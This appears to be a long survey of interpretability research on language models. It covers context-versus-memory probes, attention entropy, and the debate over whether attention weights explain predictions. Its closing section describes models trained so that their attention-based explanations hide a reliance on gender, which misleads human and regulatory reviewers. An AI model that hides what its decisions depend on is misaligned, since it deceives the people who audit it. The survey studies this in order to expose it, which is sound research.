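A linear probe that combined all layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 on new examples when it used the vectors at the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 when it used those at the last token of the name. (The score is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.) Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. The wording therefore helps predict the class, but the internal vectors contain much more information about it.

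The probe also reached 92–99% accuracy on two other sets of questions. One set always included a passage with the answer, and the other never included a passage, so a probe could have done well on both just by detecting whether there was a passage. Brink and colleagues ruled out this explanation by pairing questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe attributed 92% of those answers to memory. Its score fell to 0.72 when the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context, so the presence of the answer's words caused some of its errors.

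The hardest case is a question that the model can answer from either the context or its training. The probe attributed 87.1% of such answers to the context, so it doesn't simply detect whether the model learned the fact in training. But nobody knows the true source of these answers, and the probe may be detecting that a relevant passage contains the answer, whether or not the model used it. Context attribution methods, which score how much each part of the context influences the answer, face the same difficulty when the model can already answer from training.

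The check is clearer when the context contradicts what the model learned in training, because the answer then shows which source the model used. On prompts with a false statement, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, even though it was trained without conflicts. An earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues, trained on conflicts, scored 0.64 to 0.76. The newer probe is therefore useful when the sources disagree, but it scores well below its result on Wikipedia.

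Answers from the appropriate source were wrong less often, but many were still wrong, so identifying the source doesn't establish whether an answer is right. Errors were up to about 70% more common when the question required the model's memory but the probe detected reliance on an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more common when the question required the passage but the model relied on memory.

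### Information that is present but unused

A model can also give a wrong answer after the right one has reached its internal state. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied this by assigning "apple" to KEY1 and later "banana" to KEY2 in a prompt, then asking the model for the value of KEY1. Filler text between the parts of the prompt repeats the wrong answer, "banana", 12 times. Because the assignments are arbitrary, the model can't have learned the answer in training, and any competing answer comes from other words in the context.

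With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of 800 prompts correctly. For the trials where it named a wrong word from a list of about 50 candidates, Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the right word from the vector at the last position after the final layer. The probe was right on 74% of these trials, compared with about 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, the model never answered correctly, and the probe identified the right word on 39% of the errors.

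Karim and colleagues express the gap with two mutual informations. Let V be the right word, H the internal state at the last position and Y the model's answer. Then

available information = I(V; H)
used information = I(V; Y)

The model computes the answer Y from the state H, and computation can't add information about V, so the used information is never more than the available information. The ratio of used to available information is called routing efficiency. A low ratio would mean that the state contains the right word but the answer depends little on it.

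Accuracy alone doesn't give this ratio. Karim and colleagues convert accuracies to nats with Fano's inequality, which gives the smallest mutual information compatible with an error rate. The model's best-scoring candidate was right 25.5% of the time, which implies at least 0.45 nats of used information. The probe's 74% corresponds to about 2.32 nats, a figure they offer only as an illustration because it covers errors alone. The model's answers could contain much more than 0.45 nats. A model that always named the word after the right one on the list would never be correct, but anyone who knew the pattern could recover the right word every time, so its used information would be the full ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

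*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) raises a related objection with a small counterexample. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right, so it always answers A. A probe of the internal state could identify the right answer every time the model errs, but so could a classifier that saw only the two scores, because B's score reveals the right answer. No information about the right answer is lost between the state and the scores, and the model errs only because it picks the higher score.

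After a softmax, the probability of B in this example is 0.12 when A is right and 0.27 when B is right. If two equally likely contexts determine which answer is right, the susceptibility is about 0.018 nats. The context affects the prediction, but too weakly to change the answer. A successful probe on wrong answers therefore shows that the information reached the internal state, but not that it left the model's probabilities unchanged.

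The objection applies to the 74% result because the probe read the final layer, from which the model computes its scores directly. The right word may often have been a close runner-up to the repeated one. To test this, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on the final state of Pythia-1.4B and another on its candidate scores. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the classifier trained on the state did no better than the other. This is weak evidence against a loss of information, since the classifiers found the right answer on only 14% and 18% of those errors, and random choice among the six answers in each prompt would have found it on 17%.

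Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can evidently do the task when the assignment is close by. But the repetition also makes more information available to the model, so the improvement doesn't show that the final state contained the right word without it.

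Editing the internal state tests this more directly because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Whenever Pythia-1.4B's answer differed from the probe's, Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector to the model's state that pointed from the model's answer toward the probe's. Accuracy on 400 trials rose from 32% to 75%. The edit corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random vector of the same length. Strengthening the right part of the state can therefore change the model's answer.

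The unedited model may not use that part of its state. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) makes the same point about earlier work by Minder and colleagues, who found a single direction in a model's internal vectors that controls this choice. Shifting the vectors one way along it makes the model follow the context, and shifting them the other way makes it answer from memory. Without this intervention, the model may still choose between the two by some other means.

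## What does the entropy of attention measure?

An attention head may give nearly all its weight to one token or spread it over hundreds. Attention entropy measures this spread. For one head at position i, with n positions it can attend to,

Hᵢ = −(αᵢ₁ log αᵢ₁ + … + αᵢₙ log αᵢₙ)

The entropy is 0 if one position has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log n, if all n positions have equal weight. Raising 2 to the entropy in bits gives an effective number of positions. For example, a head that spreads its weight evenly over eight positions has an entropy of 3 bits.

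The maximum entropy grows with the length of the context, from 3 bits for 8 tokens to 10 bits for 1,024. To compare contexts of different lengths, researchers divide the entropy by this maximum, which is log n for n tokens, to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) also leaves out the weight that a token gives to itself, rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, and divides their entropy by the logarithm of the number of earlier tokens.

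Normalised values can mislead too. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over the latest eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits at any context length. Its normalised entropy falls from 1 in a context of 8 tokens to 0.3 in a context of 1,024, although the head's behaviour hasn't changed.

When researchers average over heads, the result also depends on whether they compute the entropy before or after averaging. Suppose each of two heads gives all its weight to one token, and the two tokens differ. Each head has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is 0. Averaging the weights first and then computing the entropy gives 1 bit.

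### The effect of the first token

Suppose a head at the eighth token of a text gives 0.93 of its weight to the first token and 0.01 to each of the other seven. Its entropy is 0.56 bits, far below the 3 bits of uniform attention, so the head looks highly focused. If a researcher drops the first token and rescales the other weights, each becomes 1/7 and the entropy rises to 2.81 bits, the maximum for seven positions, so the same head looks diffuse.

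The reason is that the entropy has two parts. If the first token has weight a, then

H = h(a) + (1 − a) · H_rest

where h(a) is the entropy of the split between the first token and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling. In the example this is 0.37 + 0.07 × 2.81 = 0.56. The head's spread over the other seven tokens contributes only 0.20 bits.

Heads like this are common. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia and found that 57% of all attention went to the first token of the sentence. For some heads the average was over 97%. They suggest that heads attend to this token by default when they find nothing relevant elsewhere, so they left it out and rescaled the remaining weights. They also excluded any position that gave the first token more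 than 90% of its weight, because rescaling would magnify the small remainder. The head in the example has an entropy of 0.56 bits with the first token included, 2.81 bits with it left out and the rest rescaled, and no defined entropy under the 90% rule.

Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and trends across layers can be ambiguous. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that attention entropy in the model OPT-1.3B falls steadily from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 nats at layer 23, or from about 50 effective positions to about 2. The paper interprets this as progressive refinement, but part of the drop could come from growing attention to the first token, which would lower the entropy even if the rest of the pattern stayed the same. The first token did distort another of the paper's measurements.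 Attention appeared to be about 2.6 times as high 100 positions back as 5 positions back, because the token sampled at 100 positions was the first in the text.

### Attention entropy and the model's uncertainty

Attention entropy is separate from the entropy of the model's prediction. At each position GPT-2 small makes one prediction but has 144 attention entropies, one for each head.

The entropy of a head's attention and the model's uncertainty about the next word don't determine each other. A head that always attends to the previous token has an entropy near 0 whether or not the next word is obvious. If a text is "ha" repeated eight times, the model may be almost certain that the next word is "ha", while a head that spreads its weight evenly over the eight words has an entropy of 3 bits.

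Researchers sometimes treat high attention entropy as a sign of uncertainty. Ballout et al. (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, take it to imply that the model is uncertain which element of the input is more important. But they explain the broad attention in the final layer as a way for the model to combine all the tokens. The second explanation is often at least as plausible, because information about a text's topic, for example, is spread over many words, and a head that collects it should have high entropy.

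### Broad heads, focused heads and attention distance

Early studies used entropy mainly to describe the kinds of heads in a model. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, had very broad attention and typically gave no word more than 10% of their weight. Such a head must have an entropy of at least 3.3 bits, and its output is roughly an average of the whole passage. Among the more focused heads, four gave more than half their weight to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next token, which BERT can also see.

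BERT's input begins with a special marker, and in training the model uses the marker's final vector to predict whether two passages belong together. In the last layer, attention from the marker had an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as attention spread evenly over about 49 positions. The task probably requires such broad attention because, as Clark and colleagues suggest, the marker has to gather information from the whole input.

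Entropy ignores where the attended tokens are. Rearranging a head's weights among the positions leaves the entropy unchanged, so Vig and Belinkov also measured each head's mean attention distance:

D = Σ αᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

The sums run over all pairs of tokens in all sentences. The first token also affects this measure. In the eight-token example, the head's mean distance is 6.7 tokens with the first token and 3.0 without it.

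With the first token excluded, the mean distance in GPT-2 small was greatest in the deepest layers, though it varied widely between heads in the same layer. Heads with higher entropy tended to attend to more distant tokens (correlation 0.61). One head in layer 5 was an exception, with the longest mean distance of any head (14.2 tokens) but one of the lowest entropies (0.41), because it attended to single words in repeated phrases. For comparison, a head that spread its weight evenly over a 28-token sentence, about the average length in this sample, would have a mean distance of less than 7 tokens. Since the model received one sentence at a time, these distances don't show how far back its heads attend in a long document.

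A third measure, attention variability, shows whether a head's attention depends on the words or only on their positions. It compares the head's weights in each sentence with its average weights at the same positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A focused head can match grammatical relations even when its attention depends almost entirely on position. One head in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, scored only 0.004, yet its attention matched grammatical relations better than that of any other head, because 42% of adjacent tokens in the sample were grammatically related.

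Two models can have similar average entropies but attend to different tokens. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. Their mean attention entropies were 2.00 and 2.09 bits. But when the study paired heads by their layer and head numbers, the cosine similarity of their attention patterns (1 means the same pattern) averaged only 0.63 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.98. Pairing layers by relative depth raised the average to 0.89.

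### Sorting heads to process long contexts faster

Some recent work uses entropy to save computation. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the context length, so a model can process a long prompt much faster if it computes only some of them. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes EntropyInfer, a method that decides separately for each head how many tokens to include.

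The method divides the prompt into segments and estimates each head's entropy in every segment. If a head's entropy never exceeds 0.00001, the method classifies the head as rigid and gives it a fixed budget of 2,048 tokens per segment. All other heads are dynamic, and their budget grows when the entropy changes by more than 40% from one segment to the next, up to three times the base amount. A head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so the method has to classify the heads again for each prompt.

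An entropy of 0.00001 means that more than 99.9999% of the weight is in one place. But the method computes this entropy from attention between summaries of groups of tokens, because using the real attention weights would defeat its purpose. Each summary records the largest and smallest value of every vector entry in the group, so it mixes entries from different tokens. The published procedure also omits the usual division by √dₖ, which makes the resulting weights more concentrated. A head that counts as rigid may therefore still spread its real weights over many tokens.

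With contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, EntropyInfer made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 2.39 times as fast. The model's average score fell from 48.9 to 48.6 on LongBench and from 44.1 to 42.6 on InfiniteBench, two collections of long-text tasks. Part of the speedup comes from a separate step that discards stored keys and values once the model has begun generating text.

EntropyInfer's results are weak evidence that entropy identifies the heads that need more computation. Without the discarding step, EntropyInfer scored 43.4 on InfiniteBench, while CritiPrefill, which gives every head the same budget, scored 41.9. But CritiPrefill was limited to 2,048 tokens per segment and ran slightly faster, so EntropyInfer may have scored higher because its budgets were larger. A better test would give both methods the same total budget.

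### Attention entropy and human reading

Psychologists of language have a more specific reason to expect attention entropy to be meaningful. In one theory of reading, readers who reach a verb have to retrieve its subject from memory, and they slow down if several earlier nouns fit. Ryu and Lewis noticed that attention works similarly. The query corresponds to what the reader is looking for, and the keys to the words in memory. If several keys match the query about equally well, the weights spread out and the entropy rises.

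In *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, Ryu and Lewis (2022) reported that attention entropy, computed for each word, predicted reading times independently of surprisal. Oh and Schuler describe this predictor as not very strong on ordinary text after accounting for surprisal. They add that the earlier evidence from 2021 relied on a single attention head that specialises in linking verbs to their subjects.

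They tested normalised entropy in the top layer of GPT-2 small on two collections of reading times. In Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories and pressed a key to reveal each word. In the Dundee corpus, ten people read newspaper editorials while a device tracked their eyes. The version that worked best multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed. An increase of one standard deviation in this entropy predicted 6.87 milliseconds of extra reading time per word on Natural Stories, compared with 2.56 for surprisal. It had no significant effect on reading times in Dundee. The correlation between this entropy and surprisal was 0.3 to 0.4, so the two measures capture largely different information.

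Later results are less encouraging. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (Dotlačil and Takmaz, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on Natural Stories and two other datasets. The table shows whether reading times rose (+) or fell (−) as each measure increased, and how much the measure improved a statistical model's fit to reading times, in units of log-likelihood.

| Dataset | Surprisal | Attention entropy, all layers |
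|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, key presses | +, 561 | −, 90 |
| UCL, eye tracking | +, 153 | −, 421 |
| UCL, key presses | −, 4 | +, 18 |

In the eye-tracking data, attention entropy improved the fit far more than surprisal did, but people read faster where attention was more diffuse, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Normalising the entropy didn't change the direction of the effect in any of the three datasets.

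The two studies' results conflict even on Natural Stories. Dotlačil and Takmaz tried a version of Oh and Schuler's best measure, from the same layer of the same model, and found a small negative effect. Part of the conflict may come from how the studies handled words with several tokens. Oh and Schuler added up the tokens' entropies, while Dotlačil and Takmaz averaged them. Adding gives higher values to words with more tokens, which tend to be rare words that people read slowly. Both studies controlled for word length and frequency, but these controls may not remove the whole effect.

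Controlled sentences fit the theory better. People read "called" more slowly in "the firemen that the residents called" than in "the firemen that called the residents". Dotlačil and Takmaz tested 24 such pairs on NRGPT, a transformer variant that applies the same layer repeatedly. Surprisal at the verb was about the same in both versions, but attention entropy was clearly higher in the harder one. They cite a similar result by Ryu and Lewis for GPT-2. However, Dotlačil and Takmaz measured attention at the word before the verb, which is "residents" in one version and "that" in the other, so some of the difference may come from those two words rather than from difficulty in retrieval.

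Their analysis also shows what entropy leaves out. The logarithm of an attention weight is its score sⱼ minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Averaging over the weights and rearranging gives

log Σ exp(sⱼ) = Σ αⱼ sⱼ + H

The first term on the right is the average score of the attended positions, and H is the attention entropy in nats. If eight positions all score 5, the weights are uniform and the entropy is the same as if they all score 0, although the query matches the keys much better in the first case. People read more slowly where the average score in NRGPT was low. This held in the best-fitting model for each of the three datasets, while the direction of entropy's effect varied between datasets. The average score may be less useful in an ordinary transformer, where adding the same number to all of a head's scores does not change its output.

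*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) found that normalised attention entropy predicted self-paced reading times better when it came from a transformer that represents syntactic structure than from a plain one. Each model's entropy also explained some variation in reading times that the other's did not.

### Coherence illusions

Attention entropy can also help researchers find heads that respond to a particular change in the context. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied coherence illusions, in which an incoherent story seems coherent because an earlier word matches. They tested six Dutch and four multilingual models on short Dutch stories from experiments with human readers. In one story, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if she ate an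 apple before.

The table shows how the average surprisal of "an apple" (or its counterpart in the other stories) depended on the earlier sentence for GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters.

| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Surprisal of "an apple" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | 3.6 |
| an apple | a pear | 4.7 |
| a pear | an apple | 8.5 |
| a pear | a pear | 17.4 |

The last two versions are equally incoherent, but mentioning the apple that Megan did not eat lowers the surprisal by about 9 bits. Human readers show a similar effect in their eye movements.

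Takmaz and colleagues then compared the attention entropy of every head at the word "again" between the two incoherent versions of the story, using three of the models. In the medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, most of the heads whose entropy differed were in the later half of the layers. In the large Dutch GPT-2, they were spread over more of the layers. In the multilingual EuroLLM, some early layers also differed, and the largest differences were in the middle layers. When the story mentioned the apple, entropy was higher in some heads and lower in others.

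They warn that diffuse attention does not necessarily mean confusion or interference, because a head may need to gather information from many words. The changes in both directions support this caution. Their calculation also includes the first token, so a head's entropy could change only because it gives that token more or less weight.

To test whether these heads affect the prediction, they set the value vectors to zero in the 25 heads of the medium-sized model whose entropy differed most, leaving the attention weights unchanged. The surprisal of the critical word changed in the three versions that mention an apple, but stayed about the same in the version with only pears. This would be expected if the heads help the model copy words from earlier in the story, since the pears version has no apple to copy. But they don't report a comparison with 25 randomly chosen heads, so it isn't clear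 that differences in entropy are a good way to find such heads.

The evidence that these heads matter comes from the ablation. Entropy measures only how concentrated a head's attention weights are, because the formula doesn't include the value vectors or anything computed after the head sums them. In the three-position example from the first section, the weights have an entropy of 1.20 bits and the head's result is 0.71. Swapping the first two weights leaves the entropy unchanged but raises the result to 1.93, because the largest weight then falls on the largest value. If all three values were the same, moving from fully focused to uniform weights would not change the result.

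## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

In 2019, several research groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and they reached conflicting conclusions. Until then, papers on language models had often inferred that a word with a high attention weight caused the prediction. For example, if a model classifies a movie review as negative and a heat map shows that it gave the word "waste" most of its attention weight, many readers would conclude that "waste" caused the classification.

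Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would believe it.

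People can't check faithfulness by looking at a heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these heat maps because they would trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

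### Two tests of faithfulness

Most of the early experiments used an older design than the transformer, a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer on top. The LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a vector hₜ, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight αₜ and computes the weighted sum of the hidden states, which a final layer uses to make the prediction. Each text has only one set of weights, so the heat map is easy to draw. But the hidden state at "waste" depends on the whole review, so a high weight there may not mean that the model relied on that word alone.

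Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that different weights should produce different predictions.

They compared the attention weights with two other measures. One was the gradient, which shows how much the prediction responds to a slight change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the two measures agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%.

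The table gives the average correlation with the attention weights. A range covers the different classes that the model could predict.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, averaging model | Deletion, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
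| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Logical relation of two sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The averaging model has no LSTM, so each vector it attends to depends on only one word. Its attention weights agree with the gradients much better than the LSTM model's do, which suggests that the disagreement comes largely from the LSTM mixing information between words rather than from attention itself.

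Long texts contain many words that hardly matter, and the order in which a measure ranks them is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but argue that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion. Gradients agreed with deletion better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI as the only exception. Attention weights may still identify the few most important words correctly, which τ over a whole text would not show.

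To test the second property, they first shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For one negative movie review, the model's probability that the review was positive was 0.01, and shuffling typically changed that probability by only 0.006.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two sets from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no position has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. In the negative review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was",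 and the probability stayed at 0.01.

Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them almost determine the diagnosis, and moving attention weight away from those words changed the prediction.

### Why different weights can give the same prediction

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain this result with a short calculation. A classifier with two classes computes a single score from the weighted sum of hidden states. Because the weights sum to 1, that score is also a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would get alone:

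z = w·(Σ αₜhₜ) + b = Σ αₜ(w·hₜ + b) = Σ αₜzₜ

Suppose the hidden states of a four-word review have scores of −4.5, −4.6, −4.7 and −4.6. Any set of attention weights then gives a score between −4.7 and −4.5, or a probability between 0.009 and 0.011, so the prediction barely changes whichever word gets the most weight.

Tutek and Šnajder found a similar pattern in a trained LSTM. In one sentence they examined, the hidden states of most words, even neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the final prediction. The LSTM had evidently encoded its prediction in hidden states across the sentence before the attention layer computed any weights.

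Tutek and Šnajder then trained models with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. Shuffling the attention weights lowered these models' F1 score on IMDB by 43 points, compared with 13 points under ordinary training. With the weights unshuffled, the penalty reduced the score only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1. The weights have more influence on predictions in models trained this way, though Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that this is enough to make them reliable explanations.

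Adding LSTM layers had the opposite effect. On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered the score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. The paper describes these results as preliminary, but the trend is what we would expect if deeper networks mix information from different words more thoroughly before the attention layer.

### The reply: "Attention is not not Explanation"

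In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights for two reasons.

One objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment is that it treated attention weights as independent of the rest of the model. Training adjusts the component that computes the weights together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights with numbers the model might never produce. They also searched for these numbers separately for each text, so they didn't show that any single model would produce such weights across a dataset.

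Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction can have more than one explanation. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the model combines 179 weighted hidden states into a single score, and many combinations will give the same result. In their view, these alternatives don't make the combination the model actually used meaningless.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several tests. The simplest was to train an LSTM with uniform attention weights instead of learned ones, which turns attention into a plain average. On AG News, the F1 score was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones, and on 20 Newsgroups it was 0.934 and 0.942. Learned weights add little on these tasks, so it isn't surprising that altering them has little effect. The gap was larger on the diabetes task, where the score was 0.706 with uniform weights and 0.775 with learned ones.

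They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights were similar across models on SST but varied widely on records without diabetes, so the adversarial weights for those records are less remarkable than they seemed. This variation is also a problem for using the weights as an explanation, because two equally good models can give different heat maps for the same patient, and the heat maps don't show whether the models relied on different words.

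To answer their own objection about single texts, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models. The training loss for a model a that imitates an original model b was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(αₐ‖α_b)

The first term is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), and the second rewards attention weights that differ from the original model's. On IMDB, one model trained this way reached an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, with an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. For diabetes, the F1 score stayed at 0.775 when the divergence was 0.409 but fell to 0.690 when it was 0.646. So models with very different weights can make nearly the same predictions, but they are harder to find than the search over single texts suggested.

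In their last test, they checked whether the weights are useful to another model. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and made it combine the words using a fixed set of weights. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
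| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, while the adversarial weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. The diabetes comparison is a little unfair, because the adversarial model's own score on that task had fallen to 0.690. But the adversarial IMDB model predicted as well as the original, and its weights were still a poor guide for the simple network.

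This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on informative words, but weaker evidence that the weights explain the LSTM's own predictions. A word can be informative about the right answer without the LSTM having relied on it, and the adversarial IMDB LSTM predicts well while giving those words little weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. They also say their adversarial models should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest.

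Jacovi and Goldberg trace the remaining dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test assumes that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs must reason similarly about them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models rest more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Either assumption can fail, since there is often more than one way to reach an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that every explanation simplifies, so a search for counterexamples will eventually find cases where any given explanation method is unfaithful. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

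### Removing the words with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the layers above. This is a weaker requirement than identifying important words in the text. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their tasks were predicting review ratings and classifying topics, with five or ten classes.

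In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9–14% of cases. But when removing just one of two sentences, the highest-weighted or a random one, changed the decision, it was usually the highest-weighted, so the weights do contain some information about importance. The overall rate could be low even if the weights reflect importance well, because several sentences in a text may each be enough to reveal its topic.

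They then removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this order with others. Ordering items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often required fewer removals. In every model with an LSTM-like or convolutional encoder, the number of texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did. The attention order often needed fewer removals than a random order. The comparison favors gradients somewhat, because this gradient directly estimates how the decision responds to a change in the weight.

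The encoder made a large difference here too. With a recurrent encoder, the researchers often had to remove a large share of the words before the decision changed. They had to remove fewer with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbors, and fewer still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention also did about as well as gradients or better.

### Tasks with two texts

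The experiments so far mostly concern classifying a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argue in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that this is a special case. With only one text, the score for each word depends on that word's hidden state and a fixed vector, so attention works like a gate that lets some hidden states through more than others. If the task includes a second text, such as a question, the weights also depend on that text.

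They replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, either at test time only or during both training and testing. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points or, for translation, the drop in BLEU points.

| Task | Score with learned weights | Loss, uniform at test time | Loss, uniform in training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (one text) | 90.7 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7 | 42.9 | 41.8 |
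| English–German image captions | 31.3 | 29.4 | 10.4 |

Attention clearly matters more in the last two tasks, but the SNLI result follows almost directly from the model's design. The classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can affect the answer only through the weights. With uniform weights, the model has to judge how the two sentences are related from the first one alone, and its accuracy falls to about 34%, roughly what guessing among three answers would give. The experiment shows that the weights are necessary, but not that the words with the highest weights explain the answer.

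Other evidence is mixed. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), Vashishth and colleagues also found that attention weights agree with importance measures and human judgement on tasks with two texts, but not on tasks with one. Jain and Wallace's correlations don't show this difference. Of their two-text tasks, SNLI had about the same correlations as the single-text tasks, and CNN questions had lower ones. However, the studies tested different things, as Jain and Wallace compared rankings of all the words, while Vashishth and colleagues compared the effects of removing the highest-weighted word and removing a random word.

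### Models trained to show misleading attention

A company might use attention weights to show a regulator that its hiring model ignores gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested whether such evidence could be misleading. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

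R = −λ log(1 − the total weight on impermissible words)

The penalty is zero if these words get no attention weight and grows without limit as their share of the weight approaches 1. The model can avoid it by ignoring the words or by using them in a way that the weights don't show.

One task was to identify the gender of the person in a short biography, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. BERT gave the pronouns 81% of its attention weight after normal training, and less than 0.001% when training penalized attention to them. Its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.9%. Without the pronouns it reached only 73%, so the penalized model must still have used them.

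The researchers also showed three graduate students heat maps of attention weights from LSTM models that had learned to distinguish surgeons from other physicians partly by gender. With the original weights, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the misleading weights, they thought it had influenced none, though the model was just as accurate and still relied on gender. They rated the misleading heat maps almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 versus 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

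The LSTM avoided the penalty by copying information about gender into the hidden states of neighboring words. In the biography task, it was still right more than 99% of the time after the researchers set all pronouns' attention weights to zero. A simpler model that couldn't copy information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer instead, so even a tiny weight had an effect.

The experiment shows that low attention to a word is poor evidence that a model's prediction doesn't depend on it, especially if whoever trained the model had a reason to hide that dependence. It doesn't show how often ordinary models have misleading attention weights, because training rewarded these models for having them.

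### Evidence for or against the prediction

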